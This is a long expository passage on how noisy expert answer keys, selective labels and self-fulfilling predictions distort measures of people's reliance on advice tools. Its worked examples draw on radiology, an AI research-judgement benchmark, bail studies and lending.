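A short calculation shows how much a single reader's errors can distort a score. Suppose two radiologists label the same yes-or-no cases, each is right with probability p, and their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

If they agree on 80% of cases, p is 0.887, so each is right about 89% of the time. (The equation's other solution, 0.113, would describe experts who are usually wrong.) The table shows how three advisers would score if one of these radiologists supplied the answer key.

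| Adviser | True accuracy | Score against the key |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 100% | 89% |
| As able as the radiologist, with independent mistakes | 89% | 80% |
| Exact copy of the radiologist, mistakes included | 89% | 100% |

A perfect adviser scores lower against this key than one that copies the radiologist, because no adviser can score above 89% without repeating some of the radiologist's mistakes. A very high score against one reader may therefore be a warning sign, especially if that reader also labelled the tool's training data.

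Errors in the key can also distort reliance scores. Suppose the other radiologist works through 1,000 cases with the perfect adviser and they disagree in 113. The radiologist accepts the advice in all 113, which is the best possible result because the adviser is always right. But the key matches the advice in only 100 of those cases and wrongly matches the radiologist's first judgement in the other 13. The researcher therefore records 13 cases of over-reliance and a relative self-reliance of 0, the worst possible score. With a correct key, relative self-reliance would be undefined, because there was no case in which the radiologist should have rejected the advice.

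All of this assumes that the readers' mistakes are independent, but experts often share training, textbooks and blind spots. If two equally able readers disagree on 20% of cases, each must be the only one wrong in 10%. They are also both wrong in some of the cases where they agree, and we can't tell how many from the agreement rate. If their mistakes were independent, both would be wrong in only 1.3% of all cases. If both were wrong in 10%, each would be right just 80% of the time, and they would still agree on 80% of cases.

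### A key made of preferences

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) built a test of judging which of two proposals for AI safety research is better. Nobody can check the answer the way a biopsy can sometimes show which radiologist was right. They had an AI model write 135 proposals, three for each of 45 research questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored the proposals from 1 to 5. For each set of three, four researchers scored the proposals alone, then discussed them in pairs and revised their scores. This took each researcher about ten minutes per proposal.

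Before the discussions, a researcher's preference between two proposals matched the preferences of researchers in the other pair 53% of the time, little better than chance. Afterwards the figure was 49%, so discussion alone did not increase agreement. Agreement reached 68% only for judgements that researchers made after discussion and with strong confidence. Baig and colleagues built the key from these judgements, keeping only comparisons in which the labeller's scores for the two proposals differed by at least two points. After they also limited how often any proposal could appear, 92 pairs of proposals remained.

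The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, chose the same proposal as the key in 60% of the pairs, against an estimated 77% for human researchers. Each model's margin of error was about ±10 points. The other frontier models tested all scored within two standard deviations of chance, so guessing could explain their results.

The human figure of 77% measures how often people agreed with each other, not how often they were right. For many pairs of proposals, the only researchers who had scored both were the labeller and the person they discussed them with. Baig and colleagues therefore took a score for each proposal from researchers who had not discussed it with the labeller, and checked whether the higher-scoring proposal was the one the labeller had preferred. Agreement was 83% on the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals.

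If one proposal in each pair is better, and the labellers and the other researchers were equally accurate and made independent mistakes, then by the formula above, 77% agreement means each group was right about 87% of the time. A perfect judge of research would then score only about 87% on the test. But the labellers were probably more accurate than the other researchers, because only their most confident judgements went into the key. The agreement rate alone is consistent with the key being anywhere from 77% accurate, if the other researchers made no errors, to 100% accurate, if they were right 77% of the time.

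Independent errors in the answer key would not explain why the model did worse than the researchers, because random errors pull every score toward 50% and so narrow the gap. If the key were 87% accurate, a score of 60% would correspond to a true accuracy of about 64%, and the gap between the model and the researchers would grow from 17 points to about 23.

A difference in criteria explains more. The researchers were told not to focus on how well a proposal answered the research question, but the models did so anyway. Fable 5 matched the key on 69% of the 74 pairs with proposals from different questions. Its overall score of 60% implies it matched only about a quarter of the 18 pairs with proposals for the same question. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, models improved by 17 points on those 18 pairs. A score well below chance may therefore come from a model that reliably prefers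 something the researchers were told not to focus on, rather than from one that can't tell the proposals apart.

The answer key also depends on very few people. Six of the ten researchers supplied all the labels, and one of them supplied 38 of the 92. On the forum LessWrong, a reader commenting on *TASTE* objected that the researchers had discussed the proposals before settling on their answers, while the models had not. One of the team accepted that it would be fairer to say the models did worse than pairs of researchers who had discussed the proposals. Even that may overstate the result, since a model could have good judgement and still not share the taste of these six people.

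### Which disagreements more evidence could settle

Baig and colleagues recorded the researchers' discussions and used a language model to sort the reasons for disagreement. The table lists each reason's share and what would resolve that kind of disagreement.

| Reason for disagreement | Share | What would resolve it |
|---|---|---|
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% | Reading it again |
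| Both found the text confusing | 6% | A clearer text |
| One didn't know of relevant earlier work | 9% | Finding that work |
| They expected different results, such as how well a technique would generalise | 23% | Running the experiment |
| It was unclear how far the proposal answered the question | 5% | A clearer rule |
| They gave different weight to importance, tractability and novelty | 21% | A decision about priorities |
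| Other reasons | 19% | Unknown |

More evidence could in principle settle the disagreements in the top four rows, which make up 55% of the total, but not the 26% that came from an unclear rule or different priorities.

Medical disagreements fall into similar types. If one radiologist overlooks a shadow on a mammogram, a second look may settle the disagreement. If two radiologists see the shadow and disagree about whether it is cancer, a biopsy can usually show who was right. But they might agree that the chance of cancer is 3% and disagree about whether that justifies calling the patient back, because one worries more about missing a cancer and the other about needless biopsies. No test on this patient could show that either is mistaken, although better evidence about the harms of each error might bring them closer.

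Vague categories cause a different problem, because further facts about the patient may not help. *Diagnostic interobserver variability of atypia assessment in columnar cell lesions* describes ten breast biopsies on which a local group of pathologists had failed to agree. Thirteen specialists from a British and Irish group reviewed them and then discussed them in two online meetings. The researchers had chosen only cases in which doctors later removed more tissue and found it benign, and in which the next annual mammogram was normal. These patients had done well, at least up to that point, but that didn't settle whether the original cells counted as atypia, because the word describes how cells look and not what happens to the patient. Specialists can agree at a meeting on a rule for drawing the line, which would make future labels more consistent, but the rule would be a convention rather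 than a fact they had discovered.

When evidence can settle a question, it may change who appears to be the better judge. *TasteVal* (2026) also tests AI models' research judgement, but its answer key comes from experimental results rather than experts' opinions, and the best model beat the expert baseline. The two tests set different tasks, so this doesn't prove that the labellers in *TASTE* were wrong. But someone who has read only about *TASTE* would probably ignore a model's advice on which experiment to run, and *TasteVal* suggests that could be a mistake.

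### Scoring without a single right answer

A panel is the usual remedy when experts make mistakes. If three readers are each right 89% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right in 96% of cases. A perfect adviser would then score 96% against the majority, instead of 89% against a single reader. The gain shrinks if the readers tend to make the same mistakes. It may also shrink if they talk before they vote, because a confident reader can persuade the others of a mistake, so it helps to collect independent labels before any discussion, as the pathologists with the 240 slides did.

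When a category is vague or values differ, a majority vote hides the disagreement without resolving it. Researchers can instead keep the spread of opinion in the label. Suppose six of ten qualified readers call a scan abnormal and four call it normal. If the majority view is the only correct answer, a doctor who overrides a tool's verdict of "abnormal" is marked wrong. A label that keeps the spread could give 0.6 points for "abnormal" and 0.4 for "normal", so the doctor would get partial credit for a judgment that four of the ten readers shared. But if those four had overlooked a fracture, the doctor would get partial credit for a mistake. Researchers therefore need to know why the experts disagreed before choosing which kind of label to use.

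Some cases have more than one acceptable answer, which researchers call rating indeterminacy. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025) examines it for language models that rate the output of other AI systems in place of people. Developers usually check such a model by collecting several human ratings of each item, combining them into a single label that is treated as correct, and measuring how often the model matches it. The paper shows that this procedure can select a model that performs up to 34% worse than one chosen by other methods. This could happen, for example, with a joke that people could fairly call either offensive or harmless. If raters have to pick one and most happen to pick "offensive", a model scores higher by making the same arbitrary choice.

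Researchers can also score the same predictions against more than one answer key. *SoundnessBench* (2026), which tests whether models can tell sound research proposals from unsound ones, scores them against both labels derived from ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and the judgements of experts who read only the proposal. Because the predictions stay the same, any difference in a model's scores on the same proposals must come from the keys. The benchmark also scores the models on only the proposals on which the two keys agree. This gives a cleaner key but probably leaves out the hardest cases, where people would most want advice.

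The same idea applies to reliance. Suppose a person's first answer differs from a tool's in 100 cases. Experts accept only the tool's answer in 50 of them, only the person's in 20, and either answer in the other 30. The person switches to the tool's answer in 40 of the 50, 5 of the 20 and 15 of the 30. An answer key with one answer per case marks either the person's first answer or the tool's answer wrong in each of the 30 cases where experts accept both, and the scores depend on which one it marks wrong.

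| Treatment of the 30 open cases | Relative reliance on AI | Relative self-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 40/50 = 0.80 | 15/20 = 0.75 |
| The key always matches the person's final choice | 55/65 = 0.85 | 30/35 = 0.86 |
| The key never matches the person's final choice | 40/65 = 0.62 | 15/35 = 0.43 |

The last two rows show the extremes, and any other single-answer key would give ratios between them. This person rejects bad advice 86% of the time under the most favourable key but 43% under the least favourable, and a manager who saw only the lower figure might send them for training in how to resist the tool. The person's decisions are the same under both keys, and in all 30 open cases they chose an answer that the experts accept.

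## When the decision hides the outcome

Radiologists who disagree about an X-ray can all look at it, but a bank has no repayment records for the applicants it turned down. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced the term "selective labels" for data like the bank's, where the decision determines which outcomes are observed.

Bail records have the same gap, and so do medical records, because a hospital learns whether a patient would test positive only if a doctor orders the test. A large share of the outcomes is often missing. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) studied New York City bail records in which judges released 73.6% of defendants, so more than a quarter have no outcome. *Domain Constraints Improve Risk Prediction When Outcome Data Is Missing* (Balachandar, Garg and Pierson, 2024) analysed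 data on 54,746 UK women under 45, and 49% of them had no mammogram in the ten years covered.

The missing cases also differ from the recorded ones, because judges try to detain the people most likely to miss court. About 15% of the released defendants in New York failed to appear. If everyone had been released, the rate would have been about 11% had all the detained defendants appeared, and about 38% had none of them appeared. The records are consistent with any rate in that range.

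### Which overrides can turn out wrong

Suppose a loan officer overrides a tool's advice in 200 cases. In 100 of them, the advice is to lend and the officer declines. In the other 100, the advice is to decline and the officer lends, and 80 of those borrowers repay.

| Advice | Officer | Cases | Override right | Override wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lend | Declines | 100 | 0 to 100 | 0 to 100 |
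| Decline | Lends | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| Total | | 200 | 80 to 180 | 20 to 120 |

Somewhere between 40% and 90% of the officer's 200 overrides are right. The range would be the same for 20,000 overrides in the same proportions, because it comes from unrecorded outcomes, not from chance.

A manager who applies the 80% success rate of the visible overrides to all overrides is assuming that 80 of the 100 applicants whom the officer refused would have defaulted. The manager could instead use the tool's predictions. If the tool gave those applicants a 90% chance of repaying, only about 10 of the refusals would be right, and the officer's overall score would fall to 45%. But this method would grade the officer's disagreement with the tool by assuming that the tool was right.

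The officer's refusals can never be proved wrong, but 20 of the loans made against advice have defaulted, and those defaults can be traced to the officer. If managers count only visible mistakes, an officer has a reason to override the tool to refuse a loan but never to make one. Judges have a similar incentive, because detaining a defendant against advice can't be proved wrong, while releasing one can.

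D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes encountering the same asymmetry in judging the tool itself, while consulting for a microlending company as a graduate student. Repayment records showed whether the model was right to reject loans that the loan officers had approved, but there were no such records for loans that the model would have approved and the officers had rejected.

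An officer who accepts advice also finds out whether that was a mistake only if the advice was to lend. Giving in every time the tool recommends a refusal therefore leaves no evidence of relying on it too much. The missing outcomes distort the ratios used to score reliance. Suppose the advice is wrong in 200 disagreements. In 100 of them the officer rightly wants to lend, and holds firm in 40. In the other 100 the officer rightly wants to decline, and holds firm in 90. The true relative self-reliance is 130/200, or 0.65. But the bank's records contain only the cases where the officer lent, which are the 40 good loans made against advice and the 10 bad loans made because of it, so the ratio appears to be 40/50, or 0.80. If the officer instead held firm in 90 of the first group and 40 of the second, the true ratio would be the same but the recorded one would be 90/150, or 0.60.

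### Filling the gap from recorded features

Analysts can estimate the missing outcomes from similar cases, a method called imputation. If 10% of released defendants with a certain age, charge and record fail to appear, an analyst can assume that 10% of matching detained defendants would also have failed to appear. This works if the judge had no further useful information.

Kleinberg and colleagues give an example of how imputation can go wrong. Judges can see that some young defendants have gang tattoos, which predict trouble but do not appear in the data, and they never release anyone who has one. Suppose 40 of 100 young defendants with identical records have the tattoo. The judge releases the other 60, and 6 of them fail to appear. Imputation assigns the 40 detained defendants the same 10% failure rate, or 4 failures. If their true rate is 50%, 20 of them would have failed to appear. A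 tool that recommends releasing all 100 would then seem to lead to 10 failures when it would actually lead to 26, and the judge's 40 overrides would look mostly wrong although half of them were right.

Reweighting the recorded cases has the same weakness, and it also requires judges to release some defendants of every type. If they release one in four of a type, an analyst can count each released defendant four times to stand in for the rest. But De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, point out that people arrested for murder in New Hampshire may be ineligible for release before trial. No released defendant can then stand in for them, so a model's predictions about them are extrapolation.

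Outside information can narrow the gap. In the mammogram data, 3% of the tested women received a diagnosis of breast cancer, and Balachandar and colleagues took from published statistics that about 2% of all such women would develop it. If 51% of the women were tested, the rate among the untested women must have been about 1%:

0.51 × 3% + 0.49 × 1% ≈ 2%

Balachandar and colleagues built this constraint into a statistical model, along with an assumption about expertise: at least some features, such as a patient's height, do not affect who gets a test once the risk of disease is taken into account. Both constraints generally made the model's estimates more accurate on artificial data. The average doesn't show which untested women had cancer, so it can't show whether any single decision not to test was right. Lenders rarely have an equivalent figure, because no bank lends to everybody.

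*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, considers lenders who want to stay fair to different groups as their decisions change the population over time. It proves that naive ways of handling missing repayment outcomes do not guarantee fairness. Its remedy is to predict the missing outcomes with a model, then treat true fairness as the sum of the fairness measured in the data and the bias that those predictions introduce.

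### Comparing a lenient judge with a strict one

Lakkaraju and colleagues found a way to compare an algorithm with judges without guessing any missing outcomes. They call it contraction because it starts with the people a lenient judge released and shrinks that group.

Suppose two judges each see 1,000 defendants. The lenient judge releases 900, of whom 90 fail to appear. The algorithm ranks those 900 by risk, and the analyst removes the 100 riskiest, including 35 who failed to appear. That leaves 800 released defendants, of whom 55 failed to appear. The stricter judge also releases 800, of whom 70 fail to appear.

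| | Released | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient judge | 900 | 90 |
| Lenient judge, minus the algorithm's riskiest 100 | 800 | 55 |
| Stricter judge | 800 | 70 |

Everyone in the table was released, so every outcome is known. The algorithm chose 100 extra people to detain and the stricter judge in effect did the same, but the algorithm's choice avoided 15 more failures. This comparison is fair only if the release rates match. The lenient judge's 90 failures don't show worse judgement than the stricter judge's 70, because a judge who releases more people will see more failures even with a perfect ranking of risk.

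The method depends on both judges seeing similar defendants. If the court sends its difficult cases to the stricter judge, the comparison is unfair. If that judge's defendants were 30% more likely to fail, the same decisions would have led to about 54 failures on the lenient judge's caseload, and the algorithm's advantage would disappear.

Contraction also depends on the lenient judge having no special skill, because the 55 failures result from the lenient judge's 100 detentions as well as the algorithm's 100. The lenient judge might have seen something in court that the data lack, and all 100 of those detained might have failed if released. An algorithm working alone would have to find them from the records. If it caught only 60 of them and used its other 140 detentions to catch 42 of the 90 failures among the people the lenient judge released, it would release 800 people and 88 of them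 would fail. That is more than the stricter judge's 70, even though contraction made the algorithm look better.

Even when both assumptions hold, contraction can't show what would happen if the court released more than 90% of defendants, because no judge in the data did. It also compares groups of decisions, so it can suggest that a judge ranks defendants badly but can't show which detentions were mistakes.

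### The New York bail study

Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) applied this logic to arrests in New York City between 2008 and 2013. They had 758,027 cases with a bail decision and set some aside for a final test. State law required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would fail to appear, so the researchers trained an algorithm to predict this risk from the defendant's age, current charge and criminal record.

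The study grouped judges by leniency and compared them only with others who worked in the same courthouse, in the same month and on the same day of the week. Cases were assigned among those judges almost at random, and defendants' recorded characteristics did not vary with the judge's leniency.

The most lenient fifth of judges released 82.9% of defendants. The next fifth released 6.6 percentage points fewer and had 9.9% fewer failures. If these stricter judges had chosen their extra detentions by the algorithm's ranking, they would have had 20.1% fewer failures than the most lenient fifth, or they could have matched their actual 9.9% reduction by detaining only 2.8 percentage points more defendants. All their extra detentions could have come from the riskiest 12% of defendants, but only a third did.

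The researchers also tested whether the lenient judges were unusually good at spotting danger signs missing from the data. They trained a model only on people those judges had released and used it to predict failures among people released by stricter judges. If the lenient judges had this skill, the people they released would have been safer than one would expect from the data, and the model would have predicted too few failures for the stricter judges, but its predictions were about right.

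Contraction only adds detentions, so Kleinberg and colleagues had to impute outcomes to estimate what would happen if the algorithm made every decision, including releasing people judges had detained. They estimated about 25% fewer failures at the same release rate, or about 42% fewer people in jail with the same number of failures. When they assumed the worst case, that everyone the most lenient judges detained would have failed if released, the gains shrank to about 14% and 19%. The missing outcomes mattered less than they might have because most of the reduction in failures came from detaining high-risk people whom judges had released, whose outcomes are known.

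Judges in this study saw a recommendation from an older six-item checklist but not the algorithm's predictions, so the study measured how well they ranked defendants, not how much they relied on the algorithm. The researchers also trained another model to predict what judges would decide from the same recorded facts. When they used this model to choose whom to detain, it did better than the real judges. It could have matched the second fifth's reduction in failures with 4.7 points of extra detention instead of 6.6. Whatever moved judges away from their usual pattern, such as a defendant's manner in court, seems on average to have made their decisions worse. A judge who overrides a tool because of something seen in the courtroom may still be right in a given case, but this finding is a reason to doubt that such overrides are right on average.

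### Other goals the judges may have had

A judge who ranks defendants poorly by their risk of missing court may be ranking them well by some other consideration. Omitted payoffs of this kind also complicate child-protection scores. Kleinberg and colleagues checked several that might explain the judges' rankings.

Even if judges cared more about violence than about missed court dates, an algorithm could have improved on their decisions. At the same release rate, an algorithm trained only on failures to appear would also have reduced re-arrests by 11.1% and re-arrests for murder, rape and robbery by 13.3%. An algorithm trained on those three crimes would have reduced re-arrests for them by 57.3%.

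Judges might also have been trying to avoid racial disparities. Minority groups made up 88.9% of the people in jail under the judges' decisions, and the basic algorithm would have raised that to 90.1%. When the researchers stopped the algorithm from detaining more Black or Hispanic defendants than the judges had, it kept almost all of its advantage.

Full jails could have forced judges to release people they wanted to detain, so the researchers made the algorithm match the city's actual release rate in every three-month period. The results barely changed. Setting bail too low by mistake doesn't explain all of the judges' errors either, because among defendants released without bail, the riskiest 1% failed to appear 59.2% of the time.

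The data did not cover employment or family, which judges may also weigh. For goals like these, Kleinberg and colleagues used a 1981 experiment in Philadelphia in which eight of 16 judges received guidelines based on statistical predictions. Those judges changed their decisions to fit the guidelines more often, which the researchers took as a sign that the judges had not already been pursuing their goals as well as they could. This is the weakest of the checks, since people also follow advice because someone expects them to, as some of the hotline workers in Allegheny County did.

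### Proving a mistake from bounds

The University of Chicago Crime Lab (2024) asked whether New York judges make "systematic prediction mistakes", meaning that they misjudge how likely groups of defendants are to miss court, given the defendants' recorded characteristics. In *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, Rambachan (2024) worked out when researchers can detect such mistakes without knowing what the judge saw or wanted.

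The method needs a limit on how bad the missing outcomes could be, and we can calculate one by comparing the two judges from the contraction example. If the lenient judge had released all 1,000 defendants, there would have been between 90 and 190 failures, because 90 were recorded and the 100 people detained could have added up to 100 more. The stricter judge's 1,000 defendants are similar, so releasing all of them would also have led to between 90 and 190 failures. Subtracting the 70 that were recorded leaves between 20 and 120 failures among the 200 people the stricter judge detained, a rate of 10% to 60%. Without the lenient judge for comparison, the range would be 0% to 100%.

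Suppose the stricter judge releases some defendants from a second group, who have missed many court dates before, and 65% of those released fail to appear. If detaining someone from either group does equal harm and is equally useful for preventing a failure, a judge with accurate beliefs would release people below some level of risk and detain those above it. The people released couldn't be riskier on average than the people detained. But the released defendants failed 65% of the time, and the detained ones would have failed at most 60% of the time. Private knowledge about individual defendants can't explain that, so the judge must have misjudged the risk of at least one of the groups.

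Rambachan estimated that at least 20% of New York City judges make systematic mistakes about the risk of failure to appear. The true share may be much higher, because a judge can make serious mistakes and still stay within such wide bounds. The conclusion also depends on the two groups differing only in risk. If a judge has a legitimate reason to treat them differently, such as a defendant's sick child at home, what looks like a prediction mistake may be a difference in priorities.

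### Randomising who sees the advice

The methods so far compare judges with algorithms. Researchers can measure how advice affects a judge's decisions by randomly choosing the cases in which the judge sees it. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues analysed such a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024; journal version 2025).

The advice came from the Public Safety Assessment, which scores a defendant's risk of missing court, committing a new crime and committing a new violent crime. A formula turns the scores into a recommendation for cash bail or a signature bond, which lets the defendant go without depositing money. Ben-Michael and colleagues counted a decision as wrong if the judge gave a signature bond to someone who then misbehaved, or demanded cash bail from someone who would have behaved on a signature bond. The second kind of error can't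 be observed, but a change in how often it occurs can still be measured.

An invented example shows how. Two groups of 1,000 cases differ only in whether the judge sees the advice.

| | Without advice | With advice | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released and fail | 100 | 110 | +10 |
| Released and appear | 600 | 640 | +40 |
| Held to cash bail, outcome unknown | 300 | 250 | −50 |

Random assignment makes the groups alike, so each contains about the same unknown number of people who would appear if released. If 40 more of them are released in the group with advice, 40 fewer face unnecessary bail. The advice therefore led to 10 more wrongful releases and 40 fewer wrongful demands for bail, or 30 fewer errors overall. The total number of errors in each group remains unknown, but the unknown part cancels when one total is subtracted from the other.

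The two kinds of error may not be equally bad. If an unnecessary demand for bail is w times as bad as a wrongful release, the advice changes total harm by 10 − 40w, so in this example it reduces harm whenever w is more than 0.25. A court that considers unnecessary bail less than a quarter as bad as a wrongful release would prefer its judges to work without the advice.

The subtraction is valid only if the advice affects defendants solely through the judge's decision. It would fail if judges told defendants their scores and the defendants behaved differently as a result. It would also fail if seeing advice in one case changed how a judge decided the next, so the researchers used only first arrests. Imai and colleagues' earlier analysis of the trial went further and separated defendants who would misbehave only if released from those who would misbehave either way. Separating them requires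 stronger assumptions because it depends on how bail itself affects behaviour.

The real trial data covered 1,891 cases.

| | Judge without advice | Judge with advice |
|---|---|---|
| Decision matched the recommendation | 659 (69.9%) | 716 (75.5%) |
| Signature bond, recommendation was cash bail | 195 (20.7%) | 162 (17.1%) |
| Cash bail, recommendation was signature bond | 89 (9.4%) | 70 (7.4%) |

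Seeing the advice raised the judge's agreement with it by 5.6 percentage points. This increase is a clean measure of reliance because it excludes cases in which the judge would have agreed anyway. But the advice did not significantly improve accuracy for any of the three outcomes. Ben-Michael and colleagues also analysed recommendations for cash bail and for a signature bond separately, and found no clear sign that the advice helped the judge to override it correctly.

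The last column also shows the lending problem in practice. The judge overrode the advice 232 times. In 162 of those cases the judge was more lenient than the recommendation, so the defendant's behaviour on a signature bond is known, but in the other 70 it isn't. Any estimate of how often this judge's overrides were right therefore has a range of 30 percentage points, even before allowing for chance.

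The tool never decided a case alone in the trial, so the researchers could only put bounds on how it would have done. The uncertain cases are those in which the tool recommended a signature bond and the judge chose cash bail. Each counts as an error for either the tool or the judge, but nobody knows which. Such cases made up 9.4% of the group without advice, so the difference between the two error rates could lie anywhere in a range twice as wide, 18.8 percentage points. D'Amour explains that using both groups in the trial narrows this range more than Lakkaraju and colleagues' approach would, since theirs compares the tool with the more lenient group alone.

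The bounds were still narrow enough to be useful. Following the tool alone would have led to unnecessary bail more often than the judge's decisions did, and to significantly more errors overall in predicting new violent crime. The researchers weighted unnecessary bail from a hundredth to a hundred times as heavily as a wrongful release, and the evidence did not favour the tool at any of those weights. Decisions by Llama 3, a language model from 2024, were also harsher than the judge's, though this is weak evidence about current models. The safest rule the researchers found was for the judge to follow the tool only when all three risk scores were high. In the worst case, even that rule improved on the judge's own decisions by less than half a percentage point.

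These results may not contradict those from New York, though they seem to, because the studies tested different tools. The New York algorithm learned from hundreds of thousands of local cases, while the Dane County tool uses a simple score based on about ten facts. The Dane County data also cover only that county and an interim stage of the trial, and Ben-Michael and colleagues present their findings as an illustration of their method.

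### Treating agreement among experts as an answer

Filling in some missing outcomes may not require an experiment. If nearly every hotline worker would decline to investigate a certain kind of call, perhaps those calls are harmless. De-Arteaga and colleagues used this idea to train models on selective labels. They first predicted how likely experts were to make the decision that reveals the outcome. If that chance was below a small threshold, such as 5%, they recorded the experts' view as if it were the true outcome. They left all other cases with missing outcomes unlabelled.

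They tried this on 83,311 referrals to the Allegheny County hotline between 2010 and 2014, where an investigation reveals whether a child later goes into care. It made little difference, because workers rarely declined to investigate so consistently. In a second test, they altered the data so that the experts' confident refusals were always correct. A model trained only on investigated calls then did badly on the calls that experts would have confidently turned away, and the researchers could see this only when they included those calls in the evaluation data. Adding the experts' labels fixed most of the problem.

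That test shows what happens when consistent experts are right, but it can't show that they are. Workers who took the same training or share a prejudice will also be consistent. The risk is greater when scoring reliance than when training a model, because the method makes some overrides right by definition. If every worker ignores high scores for a certain kind of family, each of those overrides counts as correct, even when the tool has found a real danger that they all miss.

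Contraction uses the opposite kind of case, where some judges would release the defendant and others would detain them. It doesn't help where all judges agree. The two approaches therefore complement each other, but only contraction relies on observed outcomes.

### Granting some cases at random

The most direct solution is to reveal some of the hidden outcomes on purpose. Suppose the bank in the first example randomly picks 30 of the 100 applicants whom the officer refused against advice, and lends to them. Because the choice is random, these 30 can represent the other 70, even in traits that only the officer could see. Say 21 repay and 9 default. The officer was right to refuse 30% of this group, so the best estimate of the share of all 200 overrides that were right is (80 + 30)/200, or 55%, with a margin of error of about 7 points either way. Before the experiment, the possible range was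 40% to 90%.

If 9 of the 30 loans default at a cost of $5,000 each and the other 21 earn $500 each, the bank loses $34,500. It may recover that through better decisions later. *Decision-Making Under Selective Labels* (Wei, 2021) studies how to balance losses from learning against future benefit. In the simplest case, which ignores differences between individuals, the best policy is to accept cases above a threshold and raise that threshold as more outcomes come in. A new lender should therefore be generous at first, because each loan also provides information, and become stricter as there is less left to learn.

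The bank loses money on the nine borrowers who default, and they may end up with damaged credit and debts that a refusal would have spared them. In bail, the harm can fall on someone who never agreed to take part, such as the victim of a defendant whom the judge wanted to detain. A hotline that investigated families at random would put some of them through a frightening process that nothing about them had prompted. Medical testing is easier to defend because patients can consent, though some would have biopsies they didn't need.

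Nobody has to be refused or detained at random, because the outcomes of grants and releases are already known. Randomly choosing the cases in which a judge sees the advice, as in Dane County, is even less drastic, because a judge still decides every case. But this measures only the average effect of the advice and doesn't reveal the hidden outcome in any individual case.

An institution could limit the harm by deciding only borderline cases at random. A bank that did this would learn whether its officers are too strict with applicants they almost accepted, but nothing about the applicants they refused with confidence. If the officers share a blind spot, the bank most needs to check those confident refusals.

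## When the decision changes the outcome

A bank that refuses an applicant has no repayment record to check. A hospital that acts on an algorithm's warning finds out what happened to every patient, but the treatment may have changed some of those outcomes, and the record doesn't show which ones.

Statisticians describe this problem with potential outcomes. Every patient has one outcome if doctors treat them and another if doctors don't. Someone with an infection might recover with antibiotics and deteriorate without them. Doctors can take only one course, so nobody sees both outcomes. Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2019) write Y¹ for the outcome with the action and Y⁰ for the outcome without it in *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*. A warning usually predicts Y⁰, since it is meant to make someone act, but once doctors act, the hospital records Y¹.

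### A good warning and a harmful forecast

Suppose a tool warns that 100 patients will deteriorate, and 40 of them would do so without treatment. Treatment prevents half of these cases. If doctors treat all 100 patients, 20 deteriorate, and the warning looks right 20% of the time instead of 40%. The warning is a self-defeating prediction because acting on it makes it less likely to come true.

A second tool predicts that 100 patients will die, so doctors withhold treatment they expect to be futile. All 100 die as predicted, but 30 would have survived with treatment, so the predictions for those 30 were self-fulfilling.

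The table shows the effect on reliance scores when the doctor's first judgement is the opposite of the tool's in every case. It compares a doctor who always follows the tool with one who always overrides it. The last column shows the scores for the same decisions when they are judged against the potential outcome that matters. For the warning, this is what would happen without treatment, and for the forecast, it is what would happen with treatment.

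| | Patients who deteriorate or die | Decisions that look right | Decisions right by the relevant potential outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good warning, doctor follows and treats | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Good warning, doctor overrides | 40 | 60 | 60 |
| Harmful forecast, doctor follows and withholds treatment | 100 | 100 | 70 |
| Harmful forecast, doctor overrides and treats | 70 | 30 | 30 |

With both tools, the choice that is better for patients gets the lower score. Following the good warning spares 20 patients, but in the hospital's records it looks like 80 acts of over-reliance. Following the harmful forecast gets a perfect score, even though it causes 30 deaths.

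The decision distorts the score only when the doctor follows the tool. An override leaves the patient in the situation the tool should have been predicting, so the recorded outcome is a fair test of the prediction. Even in the last column, overriding the good warning scores better than following it, by 60 to 40, because most of the flagged patients would have been fine. That part of the problem comes from counting an unnecessary treatment as equally bad as a missed deterioration, and better records wouldn't fix it.

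*The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* (2024) separates predictions that change the outcome from those that change only how it comes about. The harmful forecast changes the outcome for 30 patients, who would otherwise have survived, and changes only how the other 70 die, since they would have died anyway. Afterwards the hospital can't tell the two groups apart, so it can't learn that treatment would have helped anyone.

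### When better accuracy means worse care

After introducing a prediction tool, hospitals often check whether it still separates high-risk patients from low-risk ones. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows that a tool can pass this check because it is doing harm. In the paper's example, a cancer centre wants to give less radiotherapy to patients near the end of life, so it reserves the treatment for those with the longest predicted survival. The model predicts survival from how fast a tumour grows. Fast-growing tumours kill sooner, but they also respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre withdraws treatment from the patients who would gain most.

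In an invented example, 100 patients have slow tumours and 100 have fast ones. When everyone gets radiotherapy, 60 patients with slow tumours and 40 with fast ones survive for six months. When a new policy withholds radiotherapy from those with fast tumours, only 20 of them survive that long. The model's AUC for predicting survival (counting ties as half) rises from 0.60 to 0.71, even though 20 fewer patients survive.

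Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises once the model guides treatment. Such a model isn't always bad. Whether a change in AUC means harm depends on what doctors did before using the model and whom they treat now.

| Before the tool | With the tool | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors treated everyone | They treat only low-risk patients | Harm | Benefit |
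| Doctors treated no one | They treat only low-risk patients | Benefit | Harm |
| Doctors treated everyone | They treat only high-risk patients | Benefit | Harm |
| Doctors treated no one | They treat only high-risk patients | Harm | Benefit |

The radiotherapy example belongs in the first row. Only the high-risk patients' treatment changed, so the gap between the groups can widen only if those patients do worse. The good warning fits the last row if nobody received the treatment before. In that case a falling AUC is a good sign, and a hospital that withdrew the tool because its accuracy had dropped would lose the benefit.

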